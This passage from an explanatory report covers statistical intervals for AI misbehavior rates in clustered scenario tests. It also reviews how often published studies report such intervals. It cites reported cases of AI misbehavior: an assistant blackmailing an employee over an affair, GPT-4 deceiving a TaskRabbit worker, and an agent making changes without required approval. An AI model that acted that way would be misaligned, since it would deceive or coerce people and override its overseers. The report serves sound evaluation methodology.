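Two newer studies have larger clusters. *Who Gets Named* collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.26, so its 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests industrial maintenance advice, generated about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation was about 0.90, so each model's effective sample size was only about 130. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 points to 7.5, and three leading models that had seemed to differ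 could no longer be told apart.

| Data | Average cluster size | Design effect | Clustered SE ÷ naive SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (Miller) | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (Miller) | 10 | 3.5 | 1.88 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 20 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| DROP (Miller) | 16 | 9.3 | 3.05 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | 45 | about 40 | about 6 |

Repeated runs of the same task can be just as strongly correlated. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* ran agents 64 times per question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistance, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information. The paper's 26 hardest GAIA questions produced 1,664 runs per agent. Even at the lowest correlation, 0.30, those runs have an effective sample size of about 80.

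The paper's general formula for the standard error nevertheless pools all runs as if they were independent. For GPT-5's 44.2% on the 26 questions, that formula would give a margin of 2.4 points either way. The paper's table reports an interval of 28.1% to 60.4%, a margin of about 16 points, which matches the result of treating the 26 question averages as the data. The table is right, and using the formula instead would make the interval nearly seven times too narrow.

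*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* treats a high correlation as desirable because it means that an agent behaves consistently on each task. For estimating an average rate, however, a low correlation is better, because consistent behavior makes each repeated run less informative.

Other agent tests show the same consistency more directly. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent ten times on each task. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once and 36% every time, so all ten runs had the same outcome on more than half of the tasks. Nguyen ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so results varied on only 35. When Nguyen repeated the test on the same 128 tasks, the overall score changed by only 1.2 points, but that stability isn't evidence that the score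 would hold on new tasks.

None of these correlations is for misbehavior itself, and the correlation for misbehavior could be lower. If every scenario has the same true rate, ρ is zero and the naive formula is correct. But misbehavior often depends on features of the situation, such as a threat to shut the model down, so evaluators shouldn't assume a low correlation without evidence.

Clustering doesn't always change a conclusion. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) first treated 837 model responses as independent, although responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.27. A reanalysis that accounted for prompt and country still found a clear mismatch between the models' expressed values and those of the countries, because the effect was large.

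### More runs or more scenarios?

For a population of scenarios, the variance of the estimated rate has two parts:

variance = B/C + W/(C × m)

where B is the variance of the true rates between scenarios, W is the average variance of a run within a scenario, C is the number of scenarios and m is the number of runs in each. More runs per scenario reduce only the W part. In the example, B is about 0.068 and W about 0.044, which gives the following standard errors.

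| Scenarios | Runs in each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 8.3 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 6.2 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.4 points |

Going from 100 runs to 1,000 in the same ten scenarios lowers the standard error by only 0.2 points, while spreading the original 100 runs over 50 scenarios halves it. However many times a scenario is run, its runs count for at most 1/ρ independent runs. When ρ is 0.58, that limit is 1.7 per scenario, so the effective sample size for ten scenarios can't exceed about 17.

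*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found an even lower limit when language models rated the same item repeatedly. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.12 independent ones, and more ratings could never raise this above 1.13. An evaluator who asks the same judge about one transcript ten times therefore learns very little more than by asking once.

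Miller gives an example in which question difficulty is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives an example with larger differences between tasks and a fixed budget of 400 runs, where 100 tasks with 4 runs each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

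These calculations ignore the cost of writing scenarios, which can be high in propensity evaluations. If a new scenario costs as much as c runs, the number of runs per scenario that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget is

m = √(c × W/B)

With the example's values, the best number of runs per scenario is two or three if creating a scenario uses as much of the budget as 10 runs, and about eight if it uses as much as 100 runs. Ten runs per scenario can therefore be reasonable when scenarios take days to write, but 100 rarely is.

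Unlike a single run, repeated runs of a scenario can also show whether it always provokes misbehavior or does so only occasionally, which matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem. A team interested only in its existing scenarios also gains nothing from adding new ones. When the supply of tasks is limited, a team need not divide its runs equally among them. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) introduces a method for dividing a fixed budget between testing different tasks and repeating selected ones. On a coding test with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

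Shared scenarios help when comparing two models. Suppose a second model misbehaves in 4 runs of the first bad scenario and 2 runs of the second, and never in the others, for a rate of 6%. If each model had faced its own ten scenarios, the 6-point difference between their rates would have a standard error of about 9.5 points. Because both faced the same ones, the team can subtract the rates scenario by scenario and calculate the standard error from the ten differences, which gives 4.3 points. Miller recommends this paired method whenever two models take the same test, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

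### What counts as one observation?

In the 10-by-10 example, the model misbehaved in 12% of runs and at least once in 20% of scenarios. The share of scenarios with any misbehavior tends to rise with the number of runs per scenario, so it means little unless the evaluator also states that number.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how a report can mix the two units, prompts and responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each (1,640 in all), and found four prompts for which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counted by prompt, the rate is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, so they would want to know the rate per response, but Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses needed to calculate it.

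Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives 0.24%, but the 4 is a count of prompts and the 1,640 is a count of responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the number of harmful responses could be anywhere from 4 to 20, and the observed rate per response from 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of its responses in one of the four cases, which suggests that responses to the same prompt were correlated. Even with the full count of harmful responses, treating all 1,640 responses as independent would therefore overstate the evidence. Kaur recommends that developers publish the unit of analysis, the number of responses per prompt and either the correlation or the effective sample size.

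When researchers no longer have the individual results, they can use the number of prompts as the sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports some rates based on 670 responses to 52 prompts, for which only the overall rate survived. It calculates the Wilson interval as if there were 52 observations. This assumes that all responses to a prompt are identical, and makes the interval about three and a half times as wide as one based on 670. The true width is probably somewhere in between, but the cautious choice is reasonable when nobody can estimate how correlated the responses to each prompt are.

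Counting scenarios instead of runs also helps when no run misbehaved, because the clustered and naive standard errors are then both zero. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules to reach a target, using two versions of each of 40 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 never broke a rule, so the bootstrap interval had no width. The paper instead reports an upper limit of 8.8%, from a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for 0 in 40 scenarios. Treating the two versions as independent would have given 0 in 80 and a limit of 4.5%. The 8.8% is a limit on the share of scenarios in which the agent would break a rule in at least one version. The rate per run can't be higher than that share, so the limit also applies to the rate per run, though it may be well above the true rate.

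## What if there are only a few scenarios?

An evaluation can have thousands of runs but very few scenarios. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* includes a dataset of 5,200 judged responses to only 8 distinct prompts. The paper averages the responses within each prompt before comparing prompts, which leaves eight observations. The clustered standard error is also estimated from differences between scenarios, so it is unreliable with five, ten or even twenty scenarios.

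### Why the clustered standard error needs many scenarios

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that the usual theory behind clustered standard errors assumes many clusters (here, scenarios). With few, an interval's actual coverage can differ greatly from its stated level. Extra runs in the same scenarios don't solve this, because there are still only a few scenarios from which to estimate how much scenarios differ. If scenario rates followed a normal curve, the estimated standard error would typically be off by about 35% with five scenarios, 24% with ten and 16% with twenty. Misbehavior rates are usually skewed, which makes the error larger.

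In the example of ten scenarios with ten runs each, the model misbehaved in 8 runs of one scenario, 4 of another and none of the rest. The observed rate is 12%, with a clustered standard error of 8.5 percentage points after the correction for ten scenarios. If the team had not written the worst scenario, the rate would have been 4.4% and the standard error also 4.4 points. A team that misses the bad scenarios by chance therefore gets a low estimate and a narrow interval, as with the Wald formula.

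The two figures of 4.4 are equal because the corrected standard error equals the observed rate whenever only one scenario shows misbehavior and all scenarios have the same number of runs. The 95% interval then runs from −0.96 to 2.96 times the observed rate, so it includes negative rates however many scenarios there are.

Suppose again that a fifth of all possible scenarios make a model misbehave 60% of the time and the rest never do, for an average of 12%. The chance that randomly chosen scenarios are all harmless is 33% with five scenarios, 11% with ten, and 1% with twenty. When they are all harmless, the clustered standard error is zero and the interval misses the true rate. With ten scenarios and ten runs in each, the interval contains 12% in about 84% of experiments, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too low.

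MacKinnon and colleagues recommend recalculating the estimate with each cluster left out in turn. In the example, the rate is 4.4% without the worst scenario, 8.9% without the second worst and 13.3% without any one of the others. Publishing these three numbers shows readers how much the estimate depends on a single scenario.

### Using t quantiles

The simplest remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, which allows for error in the estimated standard error. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of scenarios minus one. It is 2.78 for five scenarios, 2.26 for ten and 2.09 for twenty. For the example, the interval is 12% plus or minus 2.26 × 8.5 points, or −7% to 31%.

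The upper limit is more realistic than the 28% from the uncorrected formula, but the lower limit is further below zero. When the standard error is zero, the interval still has zero width, however large the multiplier. In the population where a fifth of scenarios are bad, the larger multiplier raises coverage only from about 84% to 87%.

Bowyer and colleagues explain that the t distribution doesn't fit such data because it assumes the estimated variance is independent of the estimated average. For yes-or-no outcomes, a low average means a low variance. When they tried t intervals for the difference between two models, coverage improved, but with very few questions the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) adds that the t distribution is justified only under extremely strong assumptions, and can be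 unreliable when clusters are few or very unequal.

Economists have also developed better versions of the clustered standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues describe three, and the third, which is based on leaving out one cluster at a time, usually performs best in simulations of regressions. But for a plain average over scenarios of equal size, all three give the same standard error of 8.5 points. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) describes a method by Bell and McCaffrey that also adjusts the degrees of freedom. This method can help when some scenarios have many more runs than others, but its interval is still symmetric.

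### A Wilson interval on the effective sample size

Another remedy is to put the effective sample size into the formula for the Wilson interval, which can't go below zero. In the example, a rate of 12% and an effective sample size of 16 give an interval of 3% to 35%, compared with 7% to 20% for 100 independent runs.

This still ignores the small number of scenarios. Anglin corrects for it by shrinking the effective sample size further:

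n* = n_eff × (1.96/t)²

With ten scenarios, t is 2.26, which reduces the effective number of runs from 16 to 12 and gives an interval of 3% to 40%. Without the worst scenario, the observed rate would have been only 4.4% and the interval about 1% to 25%, which still contains the 12% observed across all ten.

Anglin tested these formulas by simulating measurements of how accurately software classifies texts when each person has written several. People correspond to scenarios and texts to runs. The simulated population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The software's accuracy varied from person to person, following a beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so the correlation was about 0.1. Samples contained 5 to 50 people with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each, and Anglin drew 1,000 samples for each number of people.

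With about 30 texts per person, an Agresti-Coull interval that ignored the clustering contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. For 20 people, using the effective sample size raised this coverage to 93.0%, and adding the t correction raised it to 94.7%. The fully corrected Wilson interval also kept coverage close to 95%. The Wald interval's coverage fell below 95% with about 3 texts per person, even after correction.

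These results are encouraging, but the conditions were mild. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to a misbehavior rate of 10%, and agent tests have shown correlations well above 0.1. In the harsher population, where a fifth of scenarios are bad and the correlation is about 0.55, a direct calculation shows that the fully corrected Wilson interval contains the true rate about 97% of the time with ten scenarios. That figure depends on treating a result with no misbehavior as 0 in 10, because the correlation can't be estimated from such a result.

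When misbehavior is very rare, the estimated design effect can fall below 1 by chance. Evaluators should then use 1 or a value from a similar test.

### Can the effective sample size go into Clopper-Pearson?

Kaur argues against calculating an exact interval from an effective sample size, because that size is usually not a whole number and doesn't count actual independent trials. Kaur recommends publishing the exact interval for the actual counts, together with one from a method that directly models the correlation between runs of the same scenario, such as the beta-binomial.

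The Clopper-Pearson interval can still be calculated with fractional counts, because the beta-distribution version of the formula accepts any positive numbers. With 1.9 misbehaving runs in 16.1, it gives roughly 1% to 38%, close to the Wilson result. But the reason to choose Clopper-Pearson is its guaranteed coverage, which is proven only for independent runs with a known n. Here n is an estimate, so evaluators shouldn't call the result exact.

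Anglin's simulations don't contradict this, since those with clustered data included the Wald, Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals but not Clopper-Pearson. They do show that an effective sample size can work well in a formula that is already approximate. Kaur's objection is therefore a good reason to use Wilson for clustered data, but not to avoid effective sample sizes. Kaur's advice to publish the exact interval for the actual counts also needs a caveat. For 12 in 100, that interval is 6% to 20%, which is much too narrow for any claim about other scenarios.

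### Resampling scenarios

A cluster bootstrap resamples whole scenarios, each with all its runs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers this method for repeated answers to the same question.

The interval for the example is 0% to about 28%, and both limits are too low. The method can only draw from the scenarios in the original sample, and 11% of resamples contain neither of the two in which the model misbehaved. The lower limit is therefore zero, even though the model misbehaved 12 times. If the original sample had included only scenarios without misbehavior, every resample would have shown none either.

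A hierarchical bootstrap adds a second step: after drawing the scenarios, it draws ten runs at random from each. This gives an interval of 0% to about 31%. The second step counts some randomness twice, since the observed scenario rates already vary by chance. In Anglin's simulations, this made the hierarchical version's intervals too wide with about 3 texts per person. With about 30 texts per person, the extra width roughly made up for the small number of people. For 20 people, coverage was 94.7% for the hierarchical version and 91.7% for the cluster version, after Anglin added an invented person with one success and one failure to both. Without that addition, the cluster bootstrap's coverage never reached 95%, and it was below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

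This success may not carry over to misbehavior tests. In Anglin's population with 30 texts per person, the second step increased the variance by about a fifth. In the example, where runs of the same scenario are much more alike, it increases the variance by only 6%, which is too little to compensate for having only ten scenarios. Adding an invented scenario with one misbehaving run and one clean run doesn't fix the lower limit either, because 3% of resamples still contain no misbehavior.

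Both bootstraps work better with more scenarios. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran coding models five times on each of 99 problems. Its two-step bootstrap gave intervals about 2.05 times as wide as a Wilson interval that pooled all 495 runs, close to the factor of 1.99 predicted from the measured correlation of 0.744.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses a different bootstrap, which keeps every task and resamples only the results within each one. In the example, this gives an interval of about 8% to 16%. That is reasonable for a team interested only in these ten scenarios, but if software reports a "bootstrap interval" without specifying what it resamples, the result could be any of these three intervals.

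### The beta-binomial model

Instead of correcting a formula for independent runs, evaluators can model the differences between scenarios directly. The beta-binomial model assumes that each scenario c has its own misbehavior rate p_c, drawn from a beta distribution, and that its runs are independent given that rate:

p_c ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

k_c ~ Binomial(m_c, p_c)

Here θ is the average rate over all scenarios, which is what the evaluator wants to know, and d controls how similar the scenarios' rates are. The correlation between two runs of the same scenario is 1/(1 + d). To fit the model, the evaluator needs only the number of misbehaving runs and total runs for each scenario.

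Bowyer and colleagues fit the model with a uniform prior on θ and an exponential prior with mean 1 on d. Their short program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from these priors and weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts under that pair. It then resamples the values of θ according to those weights and reports the middle 95% of the resampled values. For the example, the credible interval is about 3% to 33%. The interval can't include negative rates, and it allows for uncertainty about the correlation instead of relying on one estimate.

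To test the method, they repeated their simulations of 3 to 100 questions with clustered data, drawing a new success rate for each cluster. They compared the clustered Bayesian interval with ordinary and clustered normal approximations, the bootstrap, and Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals that ignore clustering. Only the clustered Bayesian interval had the right coverage at every sample size.

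The simulation's design partly guarantees this result. If a simulation draws its true values from the same priors that the Bayesian method uses, a correctly computed 95% credible interval must contain the true value 95% of the time on average. Coverage also stayed close to the right level when Bowyer and colleagues varied the average success rate, as they had for independent questions. But they always drew d from the same distribution, so they didn't test what happens when the prior is wrong about the correlation.

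That prior strongly favors high correlations. It implies an average correlation of about 0.6 and a probability of only about 1 in 8,000 that the correlation is below 0.1. This suits the example, and may suit many agent tests, but it would make the interval too wide if the scenario hardly affected the result. An evaluator with few scenarios should try at least one other prior, because the data can't correct a poor choice. Bowyer and colleagues chose the Bayesian method partly because they knew of no readily available alternative for clustered questions, but Anglin's corrected Wilson interval is now one.

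The model can also be fitted without priors. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) choose the parameters that make the observed counts most likely, and allow a mixture of up to four beta distributions. They used five attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems to estimate how 20 language models would perform over 60 attempts per problem. All their 95% intervals contained the values measured from 80 attempts, and were 25 to 30 points wide. This was an easy test, because the intervals allowed for uncertainty about other problems, but the 80 attempts were on the same 30. The intervals are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so for rare misbehavior they could again extend below zero.

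### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The beta-binomial has room for only one level of grouping, but real evaluations often have several. Runs may share a scenario, scenarios may share a template, and the same scenarios may be used to test several models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework from AISI for such nested data. A simple model of this kind for misbehavior is

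log[p_c/(1 − p_c)] = μ + u_c, where u_c ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of misbehavior in scenario c. The overall level is μ, and σ measures how much scenarios differ. Other terms can represent the template, the model under test or a setting such as whether the model reasons before answering. The evaluator supplies the result of each run, its labels and a prior for every parameter. The software returns a range of plausible values for each parameter and can use these values to calculate credible intervals for rates and for differences between models.

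*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with the cluster bootstrap. The bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to such changes. But stable estimates can still be inaccurate, because a strong prior keeps them stable even when the prior is wrong.

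A prior can largely determine the result, as it does in a simulation by Longjohn and colleagues. Model B is truly better than model A on a task with 200 questions and equal to it on two much larger tasks. The bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero, while their hierarchical Bayesian interval correctly favors B. This is largely because their prior was equivalent to adding 4,000 imagined earlier answers per task, with A at 50% and B at 52.5%.

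With ten scenarios, eight of them clean, the data provide little information about σ, so its prior has a strong influence. Leaving out the prior can be worse. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that a non-Bayesian version of such a model sometimes estimates the variation between clusters as exactly zero when correlation is weak. The software then treats all results as independent without making this obvious.

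Evaluators also need to be careful about whether they report the misbehavior rate in a typical scenario or the average over all scenarios. Suppose μ is −4 and σ is 3. A typical scenario, with u_c = 0, has a misbehavior rate of 1.8%, but the average over all scenarios is about 12.5%, because a few have very high rates. A report that converts μ directly into a percentage would therefore understate the average rate by a factor of about seven.

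### Choosing among the intervals

The table shows the results for the example, 12 misbehaving runs in ten scenarios of ten runs each.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wilson, treating 100 runs as independent | 7% to 20% |
| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | −4% to 28% |
| Corrected clustered standard error × 2.26 | −7% to 31% |
| Wilson, effective sample size of 16 | 3% to 35% |
| Wilson, effective sample size of 12 (t correction) | 3% to 40% |
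| Cluster bootstrap | 0% to 28% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 0% to 31% |
| Beta-binomial, Bowyer and colleagues' priors | 3% to 33% |

For five to twenty scenarios, the Wilson interval with the t correction is the best default. It requires no prior, can be calculated in a spreadsheet, and did well in Anglin's simulations. The beta-binomial is a good second calculation, and agreement between the two is reassuring because they fail for different reasons. HiBayES and similar tools are worth the extra work when an evaluation has several levels of grouping or compares several models.

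An interval is useful for a misbehavior rate even when there are few scenarios, because a reader given only "12%" can't tell that the plausible range is 3% to 40%. Some would still leave the interval out. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for samples below 15, partly because error rates were hardest to control around that size in simulations. That rule is defensible for comparing models.

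### When every run is clean

If all 100 runs in the ten scenarios had been clean, the correlation could not be estimated, because its formula depends on how often one misbehaving run accompanies another. The clustered standard error would be zero, and so would every rate in both bootstraps.

Two upper limits can still be calculated without knowing the correlation. If the claim is only about the average rate in these ten scenarios, the one-sided 95% limit is 3.0%, the usual limit for 0 in 100. It holds even if the scenarios have different rates, because for a given average, differences between these fixed scenarios can only make 0 in 100 less likely.

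If the claim is about all scenarios of this kind, and the ten are a random sample of them, the upper limit is the one for 0 in 10, which is 25.9%. The worst case is a population in which each scenario either always or never causes misbehavior, because repeated runs then add no information. Ten clean scenarios are less likely in any other population with the same average rate, so the limit holds however strongly runs of the same scenario are correlated. To get the limit below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 clean scenarios.

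To get an upper limit between 3.0% and 25.9%, evaluators have to assume a value for the correlation, which they can take from similar tests. The next table gives the one-sided 95% upper limit for several correlations. The middle column uses the beta-binomial model, and the last column puts the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula for zero misbehaving runs.

| Assumed correlation | Beta-binomial limit | Effective-sample-size limit |
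|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| 0.6 | 11.9% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 25.9% |

The beta-binomial limits are lower because the model assumes a particular spread of scenario rates. If the bad scenarios all had a rate of 60% and the others a rate of zero, ten clean scenarios would be consistent with an average rate of up to 15.5%. That population has a correlation of 0.53, which gives a beta-binomial limit of only about 11% and an effective-sample-size limit of about 16%. The effective-sample-size shortcut, which Kaur rejects, is therefore more accurate in this case, though it may not always be.

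For a dataset with no observed misbehavior, Bowyer and colleagues' program also gives an interval, which ends at about 20% (the one-sided 95% limit would be about 16%). The interval comes mostly from their prior on d, so it shouldn't be read as a finding about the correlation. For a headline figure, evaluators should use 25.9% for scenarios in general or 3.0% for these ten, and say which they mean.

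### When there is only one scenario

A team that runs one scenario 100 times can measure the misbehavior rate in that scenario well. If the runs are independent, the ordinary Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are correct. For 12 misbehaving runs, the Wilson interval is 7% to 20% and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 6% to 20%. This precision is enough to show that the behavior occurs in that scenario, or to test whether changing an instruction makes it less common there.

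Runs of one scenario provide almost no information about other scenarios. If the scenario was chosen at random and all 100 runs were clean, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the average misbehavior rate over all scenarios would be 95%, the same as for 0 misbehaviors in 1 run, and ten thousand more clean runs of that scenario would not lower it.

Software may not warn the evaluator about this. With one scenario there are zero degrees of freedom, so no t quantile exists. The clustered standard error is always zero, and the cluster bootstrap draws the same scenario every time, so its interval has no width. The hierarchical bootstrap is more misleading because it resamples the runs and returns an ordinary-looking interval of about 6% to 19%, which is valid only for that one scenario. A Bayesian model will give an interval for scenarios in general, but with a single scenario that interval mostly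 reflects the prior.

Rewording the prompt does little to make up for having few scenarios. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* counts a prompt and all its paraphrases as one cluster. Testing twenty wordings of a shutdown threat can show whether the behavior depends on the wording, but not how the model behaves without one.

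## How often do published misbehavior rates omit an interval?

No review seems to have counted how many published misbehavior rates lack a confidence interval. Several have counted something similar, mostly in tests of ability, and their results suggest that leaving out the interval is common.

### What reviewers have counted

The largest count covers papers that introduced benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of these papers and found that only 16.0%, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that reported a confidence interval is at most 16% and probably lower, because a paper with a significance test but no interval also counts towards that figure.

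Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, up to 2024, for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model screened the 2,189 matches, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522. Because they tried to include every eligible paper instead of a sample, coding errors matter more than sampling error. Two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, and their agreement, averaged over all 30 questions, was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They may have agreed more often on whether a paper contains a statistical test, which is easier to judge than, say, whether experts dispute a definition.

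The 16% figure doesn't necessarily apply to misbehavior rates. The review was limited to papers about what models can do, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks dealt with alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people want. Results about what models tend to do also often appear in system cards, blog posts and preprints, which the review didn't cover.

Kaur reviewed nine documents published by the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one yes-or-no harm rate in them was reported with the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials (presumably the Claude 2 figure of 4 prompts in 328). None of the documents reported the correlation between related trials. Kaur calls the review preliminary and doesn't state how many harm rates the documents contain, so we can't calculate what share were reported with exact counts. Eight of the documents date from before 2025 and the newest is from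 May 2025, so they are limited evidence about current system cards.

Kaur's standard is also stricter than a reader needs. With 100 runs or fewer, a percentage rounded to a whole number fits only one count, so "4% of 50 runs" gives the same information as "2 of 50". With more runs, different counts can round to the same percentage. For example, "1% of 500 runs" could mean 3 to 7 misbehaving runs. If the number of runs is missing too, readers can't calculate an interval.

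The reviews closest to the subject are the smallest. In a pilot study, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that nine explicitly discussed residual risk or uncertainty. A substantive limitations section was enough to qualify, so a paper could count without reporting any intervals. In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers, published between 2017 and 2023, on eight principles, and every paper scored zero for "uncertainty accounting". That principle requires a regularly updated register of unknowns with calibration checks, so a paper could report intervals and still score zero. Both samples are tiny, and one author coded all of the pilot and most of the audit. The results of 90% and zero mainly show how much the rate depends on the definition of uncertainty reporting.

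Navaie also states that mainstream machine learning papers "routinely report confidence intervals or *p* values". This seems inconsistent with the 16% that Bean and colleagues found, at least for language model benchmarks.

Other gaps in reporting are easier to document. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published results omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of cases. Intervals would help readers judge how many of those differences could be due to chance.

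*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers a neighboring field, the shrinking of models to make them cheaper to run. It examined 16 claims that a smaller model performs as well as the original. Four could not be checked because basic information was missing, such as the sample size, or because the main evidence existed only as a chart. Two of those four are among the most-cited results in the field.

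The evidence for agents is a list of examples. *FlyAOC* (2026), a test of agents that curate databases of fruit fly research, names five influential agent benchmarks from 2024 that give success rates without formal intervals or significance tests. They include SWE-bench, a set of software problems, and GAIA. Bjarnason and colleagues say that most papers on agents report a score from a single run per task. In their 60,000 coding runs, the score changed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, so a published improvement of two or three points may be noise.

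If published misbehavior rates resembled the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, at least five in six would have no interval. That is a guess based on different kinds of tests and on papers that are at least two years old. Omission has probably been common, but this evidence is too weak to support a specific percentage.

### Research on scheming

Many of the best-known misbehavior rates come from research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) assesses 19 studies of scheming and related properties such as self-preservation. Three team members independently rated each study against a fixed list of questions about validity. The questions cover cherry-picking and unrepresentative tasks but not the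 number of runs or confidence intervals, so the ratings don't show how many of the 19 studies report an interval.

The same 19 studies would be a good starting point for a direct count. For each misbehavior rate, a reviewer could record whether the study gives k, n, an interval and the method used to calculate it, and whether it accounts for shared scenarios. The count would describe prominent studies, not the whole field, because Uuk and colleagues chose them partly for their influence. They suspect their selection favors striking positive findings, since null results attract less attention.

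One of the 19 is *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which tested 16 models. In its best-known scenario, an AI assistant learns from an email that an employee is having an affair and can blackmail him with it. Uuk and colleagues object that the design left harmful action as the model's only way to preserve its goal. They also note that Lynch and colleagues thought their rates might be too low because the setting was artificial. A contrived scenario could therefore bias the rate in either direction. A confidence interval would not reveal which, because it only shows how much the rate might vary if someone ran the same test again.

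*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by twelve researchers at AISI, is the most detailed criticism of this research. It compares the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe caused great excitement by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

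Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. Their main example is a 2023 report that GPT-4 tried to deceive a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Many people repeated the story without mentioning that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. Because the prompts and transcript are not public, readers can't check what hints the model received or how many attempts came before this one.

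They don't count how many papers omit an interval, though, and their main objections are to other practices. They acknowledge that most papers report how often a model misbehaved, and they praise the field's standards for releasing code and data. But they object that the discussion then dwells on a few striking transcripts, and that many studies have no control condition. A model that behaves imperfectly in some runs may be making ordinary mistakes, so even a rate with an interval needs to be compared with the rate in a similar situation where the model has no reason to scheme.

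They also see improvement. More papers use control conditions and report statistics, and some have registered parts of their analysis in advance. As far as they could tell in July 2025, none of the main studies they discussed as evidence of scheming had been formally peer reviewed. The 16% figure comes entirely from conference papers, which is another reason not to apply it here.

### Studies that do report intervals

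Full reporting is practical even when each model has only a few dozen runs per task. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave AI agents 20 customer-service and IT tasks, ran each task 8, 16 or 32 times per model, and compared the database before and after each run to check for irreversible damage. The paper reports the number of damaging runs, the total number of runs and a Clopper-Pearson interval for each model and task. In a task that required the agent to wait for a board's approval before making a change, Claude Opus 4.6 made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs, which gives an interval of about 5% to 33%.

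Each run started with a fresh database, and each interval covers one model on one task, so the independence assumption is reasonable. Khurdi also estimates the intra-cluster correlation of damage at 0.21 across 100 pairs of model and task. That is lower than most correlations found in ability tests of agents, but with about 11 runs per pair, it still implies a design effect of about 3 for an average over all the tasks.

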